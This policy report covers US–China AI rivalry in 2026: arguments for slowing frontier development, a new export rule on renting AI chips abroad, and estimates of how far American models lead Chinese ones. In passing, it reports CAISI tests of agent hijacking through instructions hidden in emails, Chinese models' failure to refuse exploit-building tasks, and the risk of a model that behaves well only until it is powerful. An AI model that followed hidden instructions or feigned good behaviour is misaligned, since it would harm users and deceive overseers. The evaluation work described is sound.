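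Amodei has made the best-known version of this argument. At Davos in January 2026, he said he would prefer slower progress, but that an enforceable agreement with China was very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling China chips, he said, the race would be between him and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and they could work something out. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published the same month, Amodei wrote that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully.

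Some simple arithmetic shows how much there is to spend. Let 1 be the present speed of progress, and measure the American lead in months at that speed. Then

months until China catches up = lead ÷ (Chinese speed − American speed)

Chhabra puts the lead at six to nine months. If American developers worked at half speed and Chinese developers at full speed, China would catch up in 12 to 18 months. American developers would make six to nine months' worth of progress in that time, which would give them six to nine extra months for safety work. A milder slowdown would give them the same total, because as long as China continues at full speed, the United States can gain only as many months as it leads by.

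If chip controls slowed China to three-quarters of its present speed, the same American slowdown could last 24 to 36 months before China caught up, and the time gained would double to 12 to 18 months. If China also slowed to half speed, because of controls or an agreement, it would never catch up. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would slow down too if those models came out later.

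In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is presumably so small because Anthropic's competitors are continuing their own work.

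An agreement among American companies would achieve more, but it could be illegal. Antitrust law usually lets competitors set safety standards together, but it forbids many agreements to restrict output, and a joint promise to train models more slowly could look like one. Nguyen thinks people have overlooked the line in the accord that encourages the companies to meet regularly on safety standards. He contrasts it with Trump's warning two weeks earlier that the Justice Department would watch the industry closely. But the line in the accord does not mention the speed of development, and a pledge cannot suspend antitrust law. Ferguson's commission helps enforce that law, so he could at least tell the companies what they may discuss.

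### Those who reject pacing

Trump wants the industry to press ahead and police itself. On the day of the accord, he promised not to "stifle" AI, and Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Kratsios had told the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments should avoid new international bodies that could hold back innovation.

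Some opponents question Amodei's motives. In 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear so that regulators would hobble its competitors. Huang complained that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Both have a point that the proposals suit the company. But Anthropic's delay also costs it money, and Amodei's shares in the company don't affect whether his argument is sound.

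Huang makes a better objection, that safety and speed do not conflict. He said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned". Customers will not buy a model that breaks into other people's computers, so a company has commercial reasons to fix it, and newer models can help find flaws in older ones. This argument is convincing for failures that customers notice, but less so for a model that behaves well only until it is powerful enough that it no longer has to, or for one that a company uses only internally.

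Vance has shown more sympathy for the idea of a pause than his speeches suggest. When *The New York Times* asked him in a 2025 interview whether the government could stop AI development if it became dangerous, he said he did not know, because China might not stop as well. Amodei starts from the same premise, but he wants to slow China down so that the United States has time to spare. The administration has instead treated China's progress as a reason to hurry, and it has also licensed the sale of H200 chips there, which reduces the time the United States has to spare.

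Some people who are more worried than Amodei object that if uncontrolled AI would be a disaster for whoever built it, neither government gains by getting there first, and each should want to stop as long as the other does. The two governments would then need to reassure each other more than to resist the temptation to race ahead. It is hard to tell whether Beijing sees it this way. Xi's statements about human control are consistent with this view, but he gave up nothing by making them.

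### Those who distrust agreements with Beijing

Sceptics of a deal can point to the last comparable one, in September 2015, when Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Chinese hacking of American companies fell for a time, though the security company FireEye found that the decline had begun a year before the agreement. By 2018 a senior NSA official was saying publicly that China was breaking it.

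In *No Substitute for Victory* (2024), Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, and the former congressman Mike Gallagher argued that seeking cooperation with Beijing mostly makes Washington complacent. The September texts give their argument some support, since a dialogue without limits or deadlines lets both governments look responsible while continuing as before.

An agreement to slow down would also be hard to verify. Training a frontier model takes a large building full of chips. The 40,000 H100s in the earlier example would draw 28 megawatts before cooling, which a spy satellite or a power company could notice. But a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions, and satellites cannot detect better algorithms. Inspectors would have to go inside and examine what the chips were doing. China would be reluctant to allow that,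 and so would the US government, which will not let American companies photograph its testing framework.

Arms control treaties for other weapons have had mixed results. Those that relied on American and Soviet inspectors to count missiles largely worked. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. Inspectors could count chips as they did missiles, but algorithms are more like germs, which a small laboratory can hide.

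A third group would rely on threats instead of trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Wang predicted that a state would sabotage a competitor's AI projects if it saw that competitor close to dominance, first by hacking and as a last resort by attacking data centres. They thought fear of sabotage could hold both sides back. This approach needs no signed agreement, but each government must still know how far the other has got, and a mistake could start a war.

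The two ways of restraining China also interfere with each other. Beijing regards the chip controls as an attempt to hold it back, which makes it less willing to accept limits on its AI. Yet lifting those controls is also the most valuable thing Washington could offer in exchange for such limits. If Washington lifted them and China then cheated, the United States would lose the buffer that made slowing down safe. It could reduce that risk by trading in small steps, such as a batch of chips for each data centre China opens to inspectors. Item seven on the Chinese list does not mention chips.

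## The November 2026 rule on renting AI chips abroad

Chip controls hold back Chinese developers only if they cannot use the same chips elsewhere. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's H100s could rent thousands of them in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet without breaking any American rule. The Commerce Department closed much of this gap on 19 November, a week after Nvidia's chief executive resigned in a scandal about a company that rents out such chips.

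### How renting escaped the controls

US export law mainly governs the movement of goods, software and technology. When an engineer in Shanghai rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays in Malaysia. The 2009 and 2014 BIS opinions that cast doubt on the June controls on Claude therefore also left rented computing capacity outside export controls, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

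The rules on buying chips were much stricter. Since November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters of this in its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to fill its own data centre in Malaysia with H100s. But if a Singaporean company bought the chips and kept them, it could rent them all to one Chinese company.

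Chinese companies found this gap early. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* cites a *Financial Times* report that iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on the Entity List, was renting the A100s it could not buy. The US government took more than three years to issue a rule in response, partly because of doubt about whether BIS had the power to regulate renting. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to settle this. The bill would extend export controls to the use of chips through cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. It was still not law in early December.

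Moonshot's Kimi K3 made the problem more urgent. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that by August, BIS was mapping how Chinese developers legally rented Nvidia chips overseas.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out computing capacity for training AI models. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's biggest customers and that US officials have been investigating since 2024 whether it helped Chinese companies obtain restricted chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all American and local laws.

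Renting chips to Chinese customers was legal at the time. Megaspeed would have broken the law if it had sent the chips to China without a licence. Nvidia would have needed a licence to supply Megaspeed at all if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese. Investigators therefore have to establish where the chips went and who controlled the company.

The case became a scandal in early November 2026, when leaks alleged that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had had an affair with a Megaspeed executive. This would have been a conflict of interest, since Nvidia was supposed to check that its customers were not diverting chips. Later reports, summarised by Rhodium Group, alleged that Commerce had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. They also alleged that Commerce had delayed putting Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott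 Bessent and others wanted it to act.

According to the leaks, the executive was also a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. That allegation rests on unnamed sources, and Elon Musk and David Sacks have publicly questioned it. Sacks suggested that some of the people behind the leaks wanted to punish Huang for supporting open-source AI.

Huang resigned on 12 November at the request of Nvidia's board. The following week, the Commerce and Justice departments announced that the Justice Department was now leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. On 23 November the board unanimously reinstated Huang, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce Department blacklists Megaspeed hours after Nvidia restores CEO* (2026).

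A few hours later, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, its first additions since October 2025. Three of the seven are in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand. They now need a licence for anything that US export rules cover, and BIS will refuse applications by default. Megaspeed keeps the chips it already has, but may struggle to get spare parts and software updates for them.

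According to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were helping, or would help, to divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that this is not a finding that any diversion took place. To list a company, officials need only reasonable cause to believe that it poses such a risk, which is a much lower standard than a prosecutor must meet.

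One of the other companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026). The article also describes billion-dollar prepayments linked to computing rentals, which suggest how large the rental business had become. The payments do not show that chips were smuggled, because a company that could take the chips would have less reason to rent them.

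### A Commerce rule written elsewhere

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on remote access on Sunday 15 November, three days after Huang resigned and shortly before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations responded, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

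BIS normally writes the first draft because it has the engineers and licensing officers who know the existing rules. The Defense, State and Energy departments comment, and the draft goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of the White House budget office that reviews major regulations. NSC staff may call meetings and settle disputes. BIS followed this process earlier in the year for a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. The budget office received that draft on 26 February, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), but the Diffusion Rule was not repealed until the Treasury and the NSC wrote their own repeal into the November rule.

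Most agencies have to publish a proposal and consider comments before a rule takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from this, so the November rule could take effect within days. Companies may comment until 19 January 2027, but they have to obey the rule in the meantime.

The press release does not explain why BIS credited others with the rule. BIS may have wanted to show that the whole administration supported it, or to make clear whom exporters should blame. Just before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people who described the rule as the Commerce Department's work and suggested it could help the department answer its critics. Both accounts could be accurate, since a department can finish a text that others have written. But if the department had been looking for praise, it would probably not have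 named two other authors in the release's first sentence.

Rhodium calls the episode "Bessent's Commerce coup". The Treasury runs financial sanctions and reviews foreign investments, but it does not usually write chip controls. Bessent had already pressed Commerce about Megaspeed for months without result, according to the reports Rhodium cites. He and the NSC prevailed only after the scandal had weakened their opponents. This is evidence that NSC staff can take over a Commerce rule when a powerful Cabinet member backs them and the president does not object, but not that they could do so in ordinary circumstances.

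The rule was issued under the commerce secretary's legal authority, and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will decide on licences, with no regular role for the Treasury. If Bessent thought Commerce too lenient, the strict-looking rule he wrote still leaves that department in charge of applying it.

The text gives the NSC one small continuing role. The commerce secretary can add countries to a list of places with a high risk of diversion after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Marco Rubio currently holds both posts, so the commerce secretary would consult him either way.

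### What data centres have to do

The main provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence to export chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP (the export rules' measure of processing power). The same applies to companies from Macau, Russia and the other countries under US arms embargoes. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid the rule by renting through a Singapore subsidiary.

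In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly likely, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS expects chip exporters and data-centre companies to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

The requirement also covers chips that left the United States years ago. BIS regulations define a "transfer" to include a change in what somebody uses an item for, even if nobody moves or sells it. A Malaysian operator that bought chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer has therefore made a transfer, and needs a licence if it goes over the threshold. The rule avoids conflict with the old opinions on cloud computing by regulating the chip's use and leaving renting outside the definition of an export. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the old exemption considerably without fully overturning it.

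Two other provisions make the requirement harder to avoid. BIS adds up the processing power of "linked" data centres, which share work and copy data so that they operate as one. The rule also has no minimum share of American content, whereas US export rules often exempt foreign-made products with only a small proportion of American parts. Morrison Foerster warns that a US-origin chip stays under this control even after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

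Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough. Those that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which matters to any company that hopes to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips.

BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user. This should help ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such a system. But ByteDance also develops language models, and the same chips can rank videos and train models, so an inspector would have to see what was running on them to know which they were being used for.

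### How much is 12 million TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a Blackwell chip about 36,000. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 Blackwell chips

Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so a data centre can exceed the rule's threshold with its fifth rack. Frontier developers use far more chips than that.

| Group of chips | TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
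|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s | 12 million | 1 |
| DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, used to train V3 | 32 million | 2.7 |
| 40,000 H100s, enough to train a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens in three months | 632 million | 53 |
| The 100,000 H100s with which xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024 | 1.58 billion | 132 |

A developer with 760 H100s would need more than 12 years to train the trillion-parameter model in the table. At least on paper, the rule therefore leaves developers far short of the computing power they would need to train frontier models in foreign data centres without a licence. They could still train smaller models. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which 760 H100s could supply in about five months.

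The threshold is less effective against work that a developer can divide up. A large training run needs its chips in one place or in sites with very fast connections, which would count as linked. Answering users' questions, running small experiments and generating some of the text used to train reasoning models require much less coordination. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of 50 unconnected operators, for a total of 37,500. That would be expensive and tedious to manage, but Chinese developers already pay triple prices for smuggled servers.

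### Five countries, chip factories and the end of the Diffusion Rule

A second requirement targets physical smuggling. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's final customer is. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt as long as the exporter reports the shipments. Microsoft can therefore get chips for a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but a Malaysian or Japanese competitor there cannot. Microsoft would still need a licence to rent large quantities of those chips to Chinese companies.

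The exemption will please American cloud companies more than Singapore. The Trump administration had complained that the Diffusion Rule insulted friendly countries, but the rule that finally repeals it singles out Singapore, a close security partner, and Thailand, a treaty ally. BIS has a better reason this time, since it chose the five for their risk of diversion instead of sorting the whole world into tiers. But the new rule also threatens any country that "tolerates" evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls, and does not define tolerance.

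A third part covers chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. Since early 2025, foreign factories have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS introduced this presumption after discovering that Huawei had obtained dies from Taiwan through a front company. A factory could overcome it in several ways, such as having a trusted packaging company confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). The new rule removes some of these options when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in a country where AI chips require a licence.

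The repeal of the Diffusion Rule also ends the special export classification for trained models. That classification covered the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. American developers guard their parameters anyway, because a competitor with a copy would not need to pay them. But the government has abolished its clearest rule on exporting trained models while tightening its rules on the chips used to train them. If Commerce wants to keep a model's parameters in the country, it will probably need to send another letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June.

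### What renting is worth to Chinese developers

Rhodium's projections give some idea of how much the American compute advantage depends on rented and smuggled chips. Both scenarios assume that the government closes the unregulated routes. In the looser scenario, Trump makes a deal that still lets Chinese companies rent through the big US cloud companies, where Washington can monitor them. In the stricter one, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on renting and also withdraw the H200 licences. The table adds Rhodium's figures for 2027 and converts its ratios into percentages.

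| Chinese firms' compute as a percentage of US compute | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser policy | 14% | 20% | 33% |
| Strict controls | 8% | 6% | 20% |

These are shares of a total that is growing fast, so 6% in 2030 could still be more computing power than 8% in 2027.

American policy has most of its influence in the near term. In 2027, strict controls would leave Chinese firms with a little over half the compute they would have under the looser policy. By 2030, if controls are strict, output from China's own factories would matter more than American policy, and that output is also what American officials can control least.

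How much 2027 matters depends largely on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic and its allies think the first country to achieve it could gain a lasting lead, so they would accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2030 in exchange for a weaker Chinese AI industry in 2027. Huang regards it as another step in ordinary progress. If he is right, the later columns matter at least as much.

The November rule fits either scenario. Commerce could refuse every application from an operator with Chinese customers, or it could approve those from American cloud companies and refuse the rest. Bessent has led trade talks with Beijing, and the administration could also use its power to grant licences as leverage. Rhodium expects fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House to produce an inconsistent mix of the two scenarios, with some of the drawbacks of each.

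### Objections from industry

Morrison Foerster's lawyers object most strongly to several claims in the rule about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies before November. The firm calls these claims "contestable". An operator that relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 had good reason to think it was acting legally. If BIS now treats that business as a violation, or punishes operators for it by withholding future chips, they will be less willing to rely on anything else BIS tells them.

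They also expect arguments over the threshold and over which sites count as linked. Most large cloud companies connect their data centres so that customers can move work between them and keep backups. Under a broad reading of the definition, a company's Chinese business could be added up across a whole region. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping Chinese customers' computing separate from everyone else's, which is possible but loses some of the efficiency that makes cloud computing cheap.

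These complaints come from lawyers whose clients have money at stake, but the disruption is real. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, collects reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro are reportedly refusing to deliver servers that customers there had already ordered. Data-centre companies with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have frozen loans for related projects. Some of these projects presumably have no Chinese customers. But if the reports are right, the rule began to work before BIS had refused any licences under it, because companies did not want to be the first to test it.

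### Can BIS enforce it?

The evidence on smuggling suggests that a licence requirement alone will not be enough. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be roughly a million H100s, assuming each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. The Center for a New American Security's middle estimate for 2024 was much lower, at 140,000 smuggled chips, but it covers fewer years.

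Their case relies partly on public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan, but not in Taiwan's figures as an export to China.

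This shows that many servers take an indirect route, which is legal for ordinary servers. SemiAnalysis uses price to estimate how many contain AI chips. The shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far more than an ordinary server costs, and totaled at least $11 billion in 2026. It is hard to think of another kind of server that would cost so much, though an average can hide wide variation in price, and customs forms do not list the chip inside.

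Renting is harder to police than shipping. An inspector can count the chips in a building and check their serial numbers, but needs the operator's customer records to find out who is using them. Those records may name a shell company renting for someone else. BIS has never had many people for such work. In 2025 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the Center for a New American Security. The rule shifts much of the burden to the data-centre companies, which know their customers better than BIS does but also earn money from them.

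The rule applies to customers based on where they have their headquarters, whatever model they run. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the foreign data centres that spread American chips and cloud services also give Chinese models a platform. A Brazilian company can still run Moonshot's Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips for Brazilian users. This gives Moonshot users and influence but no computing power for training its next model, so it is a problem for American sales more than for the chip controls.

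Nanos and colleagues note a remaining gap inside the United States, where Chinese companies may still build data centres and use them from abroad. Because the chips never leave the country, there is no export for BIS to license. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap too, since it would cover the use of the chips instead of their movement. Until then, a Chinese developer that loses access to H100s in Malaysia can look for them in the United States. American officials could at least inspect those chips more easily and go to court to have them switched off.

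## How far US frontier models are ahead

Chip controls, defences against distillation and proposals to slow down all depend on how far American models are ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra put the lead at six to nine months in July 2026. Other estimates from the same year range from two to eight months, depending largely on who chose the tests.

### Measuring a lead in months

A lead in months is the time between the day a US model first reached a certain score and the day a Chinese model first matched it.

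In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Commerce Department's testing body judged that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.AI released on 16 June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, so the lag was

11 December 2025 to 16 June 2026 = 187 days, or about six months

In hacking alone, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which makes the lag about four months.

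A lag measured this way is shortest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out and then grows by a day every day until the next one, so estimates made just after a Chinese release will be lower than those made just before it.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculates that the best models have improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as they did before. A model that is seven months behind today therefore trails by nearly twice as much progress as one that was seven months behind in 2023.

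### Epoch AI's estimate

Yusuf Mahmood told Congress in April that China was about seven months behind, citing Epoch AI. The institute combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

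Epoch AI's published scores can be used to estimate the US lead. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025, scored 145.1. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level with 146.8 on 16 April, 204 days (just under seven months) earlier. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released later in November, scored 154.0, about nine points more than Kimi. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that rate a nine-point gain takes a little under eight months.

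The two methods agree well here, but the scores are uncertain. The margin of error on Kimi K2 Thinking's score spans about four points, or three and a half months of progress. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, it spans 13 points, or nearly a year. The average lag across many models is much more reliable than the lag of any one model.

Epoch AI's later figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. In May 2026 Epoch found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind since January, compared with three months in its October 2025 estimate. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese, so these figures are a rough update on China, though they leave out closed Chinese models.

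Those four months corresponded to eight points, but at 14 points a year, eight points should have taken seven months. A likely reason is that the frontier moves in jumps. Just after a big American release, a Chinese model can be many points behind even though American models were at its level only recently.

### CAISI's evaluations

CAISI treats AI models like students sitting an exam. Its statistical method, item response theory, estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, from the pattern of successes and failures:

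probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Because the method accounts for the difficulty of the tests, CAISI can compare models even if it ran different sets of tests on them. CAISI reports ability on a scale like chess ratings, where 400 more points multiply the odds of success by ten.

In May, CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a task, so it should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, released in August 2025, which put it roughly eight months behind the US frontier.

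CAISI also compares costs. NIST announced that CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, found the company's models behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the evaluation used 19 benchmarks and found the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. By May 2026 DeepSeek had caught up on cost. Its V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

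The security results have improved too. CAISI tests whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email or document that the agent reads. None of the publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It also withstood CAISI's custom attacks better than other open-weight models, though not as well as closed American models. But it did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

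CAISI's numbers deserve more trust than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's summary of them. When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, he declared that it showed "American AI dominates". His department, which is CAISI's parent, has an interest in finding an American lead. Some of CAISI's tests are also secret, so outsiders cannot repeat them. But CAISI committed itself to its set of tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and Britain's AISI independently found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks.

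### Why the measurements disagree

DeepSeek's own tests suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, while CAISI's tests suggested it was eight months behind. Both sets of results can be accurate, because the gap varies greatly from test to test. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, in per cent, show how much it varies.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
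|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Repairs to public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building exploits for a browser's code (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The mathematics test is too easy to separate the models. PortBench is hard, and it is private, so developers cannot train on its questions or tune their models to do well on it. Z.AI said GLM-5.2 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

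SPAR (2026), an AI safety research programme, compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same models. The developers' scores were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. The comparison does not show whether Chinese companies choose more favourable tests. SPAR also found that the measured gap between the countries varied almost fivefold depending on the metric.

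#### Long tasks

Chinese models do worse on long tasks than on short ones. In July the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to the institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times.

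Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suggests that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed models. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. Small differences in reliability could also leave open-weight models further behind on long tasks, because errors accumulate. If a model has to get 32 steps right in a row, one that succeeds at 98% of steps will finish 52% of the time, and one that succeeds at 95% will finish only 19% of the time. Real agents can retry a failed step, so this exaggerates the effect, but a model that is nearly as good at answering single questions can still be much worse at long tasks.

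Evaluators disagree about how well GLM-5.2 hacks. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, that found it on a par with the leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws. CAISI found it clearly weaker than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Finding a flaw is easier than building a working exploit for it, which may account for much of the difference.

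#### Price and unreleased models

Chinese models look better when price is considered, as it is by most customers. Axios put GLM-5.2's running cost at about half that of its American competitors. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* cites an estimate by the testing company Artificial Analysis that developers could get similar coding and agentic abilities for as little as a quarter of the price. For a company that wants adequate code at a low price, China may not be behind at all. Price matters much less to an intelligence agency looking for a flaw in a foreign network.

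Any estimate of the lag also depends on what counts as a release. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that the model can build complete exploits by itself, much as Claude Mythos Preview can. Its release came four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but only two months after Anthropic first put a model of that class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. Anthropic must also have had Mythos for some time before announcing it. American companies often use their best models internally for months, so the true lead is probably longer than the one measured from public dates.

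Chinese developers also have unreleased models, but they have tended to publish quickly because doing so wins them users. However, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. If it did, the measured gap would widen even if Chinese research continued as before.

#### Gaps in per cent

Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research company, put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3%.

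A percentage gap depends on the scale used, so these figures should not be read as one series in which the gap tripled in a month and then shrank again. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro's 800 points are 37% below GPT-5.5's 1,260. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the gap would fall to 20% even though the models had not changed. Percentages are useful only for comparing results from the same source over time.

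### Did the gap narrow in 2026?

The US lead narrowed until late summer and has probably widened a little since. Estimates of the lead are easiest to compare when they are given in months and name a specific American model.

| Chinese model | American model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
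| GLM-5.2, hacking only | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026, building exploits only | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 months |

Between V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, Chinese models advanced as far in about two months as American models had in four. Part of this gain may come from a change in CAISI's tests. CAISI tested V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, on which it scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The results for GLM-5.2 do not include those puzzles, and leaving out one of V4 Pro's weakest areas could make GLM-5.2 look closer to the frontier.

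However, other evidence also suggests that the gap is narrowing. In AISI's hacking tests, open-weight models were four to seven months behind in 2026, compared with six to ten months in 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence's 6% gap in June was down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By mid-September, a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware).

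Progress was uneven across Chinese companies. Kimi K3, which came out in July and alarmed Washington, was better at hacking than GLM-5.2. But Mythos Preview was frightening because it could build the most severe kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target's machine. K3 built none in 41 tasks, while the best American models built 20 on average. The members of Project Glasswing therefore kept their head start until GLM-5.3 arrived in August.

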